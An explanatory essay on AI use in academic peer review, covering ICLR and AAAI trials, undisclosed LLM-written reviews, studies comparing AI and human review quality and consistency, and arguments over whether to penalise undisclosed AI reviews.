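The table compares these arrangements with a review that a reviewer had an LLM write without telling anyone.

| Arrangement | Who knows | Who answers for the content | Confidentiality | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 feedback | The reviewer and program chairs | The reviewer | The agent received no names of authors or reviewers | Added to, after the reviewer had written a full review |
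| AAAI-26 review | Everyone who can see the review | No single person | OpenAI agreed not to log papers or train on them | Added to |
| Paper Assistant Tool | The paper's authors | The authors, who choose what to change | Google agreed not to train on papers and to delete them | Left to the reviewers |
| Undisclosed AI review | The reviewer | The reviewer, who may not have checked it | Depends on the service the reviewer used | Replaced, if the LLM made the assessment |

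A chair who sees AAAI's label on an AI review can give less weight to its comments on novelty, whereas an undisclosed AI review looks like an independent expert's opinion. Two undisclosed AI reviews of the same paper are especially misleading, because LLMs tend to make the same points and a chair would probably take their agreement as confirmation.

ICLR's feedback agent was less open than AAAI's system in this respect. The trial was public knowledge, but authors couldn't see which comments the agent had influenced. One reviewer pasted two of the agent's suggested questions word for word into a review, and the paper's authors would naturally have read them as the reviewer's own.

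An undisclosed AI review has an advantage over AAAI's official ones, because the reviewer who submitted it can be held responsible. ICML held reviewers responsible when it rejected papers over their LLM use. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) answers the question of who is responsible for a wrong or harmful AI review by saying that humans make all the decisions and senior committee members must exclude harmful content. That leaves nobody to defend or withdraw a mistaken criticism. Authors who reached the second phase could rebut the AI review, but the system did not update it in response.

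The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, lets reviewers use generative AI if they disclose it, evaluate the paper themselves and check any AI analysis they rely on. ICLR's 2026 rule similarly aimed to have reviewers disclose AI use and remain responsible for their reviews.

A conference can negotiate confidentiality terms with an AI company that an individual reviewer would find hard to get, and it can tell authors what those terms are. When a reviewer uses AI without disclosing it, only the reviewer knows which AI company received the paper. AAAI's arrangement still required authors to trust OpenAI with every paper in full review, whereas Google's tool processes a paper only if one of its authors asks.

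At AAAI, the AI review was added to a paper's two human reviews and replaced neither. If one of those two reviewers had secretly left the assessment to an LLM, the paper would have had only one human judgement in the first phase. An official AI review makes a secret one even less useful, since the chairs already have an AI's opinion, probably from a better system. But it doesn't reduce the reviewer's workload, so the temptation to use an LLM secretly remains. The ICML survey by Kim and colleagues showed that a ban doesn't remove that temptation either.

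## How AI reviews compare with human reviews in quality

A secret AI review misleads authors and chairs even if it is good, but it does less damage if the LLM judges papers as well as an expert. In October 2026, King and Worthington, of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, reported that AI reviews are now better than human ones by every measure they could construct.

### A comparison with well-paid reviewers

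King and Worthington wanted to test AI against human reviewers at their best, so they used reviews from rapidPeer, a service their institute developed to give university faculty comments on drafts before they submit them to journals. rapidPeer pays outside experts well to read the whole anonymized draft and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality as high or very high, and former journal editors told the researchers that the reviews were among the best they had seen. The comparison covered 124 drafts and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026.

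Claude Opus 4.8, an LLM from Anthropic, reviewed each draft at its maximum reasoning setting under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it got the same guidelines as the human reviewers and had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it got a prompt designed for an AI reviewer and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

The main judge was another LLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It compared the human and AI reviews of each draft overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly selected pairs each, without knowing that an AI had written one of the reviews.

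| Measure | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference, from the reviews alone | GPT-5.5 | AI review won 132 of 134 pairs, two undecided |
| Overall preference, with the draft at hand | GPT-5.5 | AI review won at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Overall preference, from the reviews alone | Three former editors | AI review chosen in 26 of 30 judgements |
| Incorrect claims about the draft | Separate audit | AI 5.5%, human 15.9% |

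The AI reviews also did better than the human reviews in each of the seven areas and cited no invented sources. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments for the matched AI reviews and 152 of 956 for the human ones. The audit counted a claim as wrong only if the draft contained evidence against it. It therefore measured how accurately reviewers read the draft, not whether they found its most important problems.

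### What could have swayed the judges

LLMs may prefer text written by LLMs. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company so that it would not be grading its own model family, but favouritism within a family may not have been the main risk. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested whether judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google favour their own model families and found no such favouritism on average. It notes, however, that its test can't detect a preference that all three share, such as one for a certain style of prose.

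King and Worthington tested for a preference for the AI's style by rewriting the human reviews in that style. The AI reviews kept their advantage, including among reviews of similar length, according to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026). The length check matters because padding also raises ratings. In a randomized trial that Nihar Shah presented at a NeurIPS tutorial, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), researchers lengthened reviews without adding useful information, for example by copying in the paper's abstract. Readers gave the padded reviews an average of 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73.

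Rewriting a review changes its wording but keeps its points, and Duarte and colleagues found that LLMs reviewing the same paper tend to raise the same points. GPT-5.5 may therefore have rated Claude's objections highly partly because it would have made them itself. The editors didn't share that bias, and their result of 26 out of 30 is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval is roughly 70% to 95%, or wider if all three editors judged the same ten pairs. But the editors hadn't read the drafts, so they could have failed to notice when a persuasive criticism was wrong.

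*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) raises further objections. Nearly all the drafts were quantitative, an LLM chose the areas in which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts on the drafts' subjects. The choice of areas could have skewed the results in those areas, but it can't explain the editors' overall preference. Erz still thinks LLMs are excellent at reviewing and uses them to find remaining problems in drafts before showing the drafts to colleagues.

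King and Worthington disclose a conflict of interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, which sells the work of human experts. If anything, this would have given them a reason to prefer the opposite result.

This is good evidence that a strong LLM can give authors more thorough and accurate comments than a conscientious expert. It is weaker evidence about how well an LLM can judge which papers to accept, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a draft suits a particular journal, while ICLR's reviewers had to recommend acceptance or rejection. King and Worthington did not track whether the comments led to better papers, and they say more evidence is needed before applying their results beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences.

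### Evidence from other fields

King and Worthington cite two comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from an AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, since the first study looked at the points the reviews raised and the second relied on editors' ratings. Editors could rate a clear, well-organised review highly even if it made only obvious points.

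Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four LLMs review 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals had published that year. The LLMs recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, though the rate ranged from 17.5% to 100% depending on the model. When Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, individual models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The models differed widely in quality as reviewers, but the study doesn't show whether people would have done better, because no human reviewers did the same task.

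The AI's lead also looks smaller when its reviews are compared with those of the best of several human reviewers. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, expert scientists judged every point in a set of reviews. GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

Machine learning papers typically have a long appendix after about nine pages of main text. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest GPT and Claude models took more than half of their criticisms from the appendix, while human reviewers in earlier years took only 8.4% from it. Authors often put proofs and experimental details there, so an LLM may catch mistakes that people miss. But a reviewer who gives a missing detail in the appendix as much weight as a flaw in the main argument will misjudge the paper.

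*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for ICLR, from 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single LLM's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But eight LLMs from different model families together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Some of the missed criticisms were probably mistaken or trivial, given the error rate that King and Worthington found among much better-paid reviewers, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

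### How often AI and human reviewers agree

An LLM can also give different answers when asked to review the same paper twice. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers, and two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

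Despite the article's title, 56.5% is the share of papers for which the score did not drift. Ten identical scores is also a strict requirement. Suppose no paper got more than two different scores from GPT-6 Sol. For a paper with some variation, the scores could have split anywhere from nine against one to five against five, so two randomly chosen runs would agree between 80% and 44% of the time. Over all papers, the chance that two runs agree is then between

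0.565 + 0.435 × 0.44 ≈ 76% and 0.565 + 0.435 × 0.80 ≈ 91%

Scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Other tests found more variation. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had LLMs review ICLR 2026 papers repeatedly and measured a typical spread (standard deviation) of about 0.5 to 1.24 points, depending on the model.

Human reviewers often disagree with each other much more than this. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review some of the same submissions. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that roughly half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that the two committees' scores in 2021 had a correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

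These tests measure different things, though, because the Auckland team ran the same reviewer repeatedly, while NeurIPS compared different people. A person couldn't review a paper ten times without remembering it. A fairer comparison is between the NeurIPS committees and different AI models. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 papers, and the rank correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Most pairs of AI reviewers may therefore agree less than the NeurIPS committees did, although averaging several people's scores gives a committee an advantage.

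Repeatability also doesn't measure accuracy. A model that gave every paper a 6 would repeat its score 100% of the time. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Claude Sonnet and a system called Jev were the most consistent reviewers when asked only for a rating. Each changed its rating for about one paper in 20, but Jev rated at least 80% of the papers a weak accept or better, while Sonnet rated at most 17% that highly.

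### A careful AI review and a pasted one

King and Worthington's AI reviews differ from the ones that reviewers pasted into ICLR's forms in October 2025. They used Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than any those reviewers could have used, at its highest reasoning setting. They also gave it detailed guidelines and a complete draft, including the figures. A hurried reviewer may have used a free chatbot, typed a sentence or two, and not noticed that the chatbot hadn't read the figures.

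Better prompting alone makes less difference than one might expect. Georgantas, who works on a commercial reviewing system, compared that system with a one-paragraph prompt on 100 ICLR 2026 papers, using GPT-5.4 for both. The full system's scores predicted ICLR's decisions with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the short prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But the short prompt's scores were much less consistent. When Georgantas repeated the scoring, they typically varied by 2.8 points out of 100 for the same paper, compared with 0.7 for the full system. AAAI's test with planted faults showed a clearer benefit for the content of reviews.

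Reviews pasted from a chatbot may also repeat advice that authors already have. Emi points out that most authors probably ask an LLM to review their paper before they submit it, so they have already seen the obvious criticisms. Emi also describes AI reviews at ICLR as long but with little substance, and says they request experiments very similar to ones already in the paper. These are impressions from the company that sells the detector, but they fit Baumann and colleagues' finding that the scores in AI-labelled reviews predicted ICLR's decisions less well than those in human reviews.

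The human reviews at ICLR also differed from rapidPeer's. Turner quotes Paul Bloom, the editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, who suggests that AI should be compared with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. A pasted AI review might well be better than what the same person would have written in twenty minutes, but nobody has tested this directly. At ICML, area chairs gave almost equal ratings to reviews written under the permissive and conservative policies, but most of those reviewers probably didn't leave the whole review to an LLM.

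### Imas's argument for penalties

If an AI review might be as good as the human review it replaces, why should a conference punish anyone for submitting one? Emi answers with an argument by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago. It has four steps:

1. If AI judgement is good enough to replace human judgement, conferences should run the LLM themselves and assign scores automatically.
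2. If they want human judgement, they can't let reviewers submit AI reviews freely. AI reviews take so much less effort that they would crowd out human ones within a few review cycles.
3. Conferences can't solve this by accepting only the good AI reviews, because finding out whether a review is good takes as much work as reviewing the paper.
4. Conferences that want human judgement must therefore penalise fully AI-generated reviews.

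Imas describes the outcome in the second step as a pooling equilibrium, an economics term for when different types of people all send the same signal, so nobody can tell them apart. Here, careful and careless reviewers would all submit polished AI text, and chairs couldn't tell who had read the paper.

#### Whether conferences could automate reviewing

King and Worthington's results suggest that a conference could already automate much of the advice it gives authors, but automating decisions would be riskier. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, four of the six AI reviewers rated 80% to 99% of papers a weak accept or better, and the other two rated only 7% to 17% that highly. ICLR accepted 27.4%. A conference could ignore the absolute scores and accept the top-ranked 27%, but the models also rank papers differently, so its choice of model would still determine whether many papers were accepted.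 Even updating a model can change decisions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol would have accepted 29% of a set of ICLR 2027 papers and GPT-6.1 Sol only 4%.

Authors would also have a strong incentive to manipulate an AI review system. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, Science News, 2026) reported that AI reviewing tools are vulnerable to this. Human reviewers are open to flattery and pressure too, but an author has to influence each one separately and usually doesn't know who they are. If one LLM reviewed every submission, the same trick could work on thousands of papers.

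King and Worthington have a proposal that might reduce this risk. Authors would run the journal's official AI prompt on their paper and submit the resulting review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. As Turner describes the plan, the editor would compare that review with a second AI review from a secret prompt, call in human reviewers for hard cases, and make the decision. Turner thinks someone accountable has to decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish.

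#### The case for using both

A conference can use both AI and human judgement, though the argument's first two steps seem to present them as alternatives. Emi suggests putting a good LLM review next to the human reviews to make sure they aren't just restating the obvious. AAAI did something similar.

Mueller's results support this. The eight LLMs together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. A simple model shows how correlation limits a panel. If *k* reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*, their average score is as accurate as that of

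k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, this gives 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. Adding more reviewers of the same kind could never raise it above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Mueller tried six remedies, such as using more diverse models and discouraging conformity, and none restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

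The first AI review of a paper may add a lot and later ones little, while a human reviewer can contribute points that all the LLMs missed. Combining AI and human reviews only works if the chair knows which are which, which is a reason to penalise undisclosed AI reviews even if they are good.

#### Whether AI reviews would crowd out human ones

AI reviews are cheaper than human ones. The 23,652 reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cost about 5.8 cents each at October 2026 prices, while a person needs hours to read a paper properly.

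The prediction that they would crowd out human judgement within a few cycles is less certain. Shen and Wang's estimates for ICLR rose from zero to 20% in two years, which fits it. The appendix study offers another hint. The share of criticisms about appendix material in human reviews rose from 8.4% to 27.6% after newer models came out. If LLMs take at least half of their criticisms from the appendix and nothing else changed, they would have supplied up to 46% of the criticisms in recent human reviews:

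(27.6 − 8.4) / (50 − 8.4) ≈ 46%

Longer appendices could explain some of the rise, so this is an upper estimate. The rise still suggests that LLMs may influence judgements even in reviews that people write themselves.

However, half of the reviewers in ICML's survey said they had not used an LLM, even though it would have saved them time. Some people evidently review carefully because they think they should, and an argument based only on effort doesn't account for them. Fewer people may review carefully if they see others submit pasted reviews without being penalized.

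#### Whether checking a review costs as much as writing one

This is partly true. Anyone can quickly look up a reference, and authors will readily point out a claim that their paper contradicts. Omissions from a review are much harder to notice, and Mueller's results suggest that they are a major weakness of AI reviews. A chair would have to read the paper closely to find them. Shah's trial showed that readers who judge a review without doing so can be misled by its length.

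But chairs have the same trouble with careless human reviews. Before LLMs, lazy reviews were usually short and vague, so chairs could at least recognise them. LLMs make this existing problem worse by removing that clue.

#### What conferences should penalise

Journals have different rules on whether referees may use AI. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft their reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable for the result. Elsevier, which publishes a rival journal, forbids uploading any part of a manuscript to an AI tool. The *Journal of Finance* rule may suit a journal whose editor knows each referee and can stop inviting those who review poorly. ICLR can rely on reputation much less because it had 18,000 reviewers, most of whom were required to review.

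Penalties also don't deter everyone. Some reviewers under ICML's ban told Kim and colleagues they had used an LLM anyway, though many may have expected nobody to find out. A penalty works only if reviewers think they might be caught, and AI-text detectors wrongly flag reviewers too often to justify automatic punishment.

Imas's argument also supports penalising only reviews that contain no human judgement. A detector can't reliably single these out, because Pangram gives the same label to most reviews that an LLM expanded from a person's notes. ICLR's 2027 rule fits the argument better. Reviewers who use an LLM must submit the assessment they wrote themselves, so a chair can penalise those who never made one.
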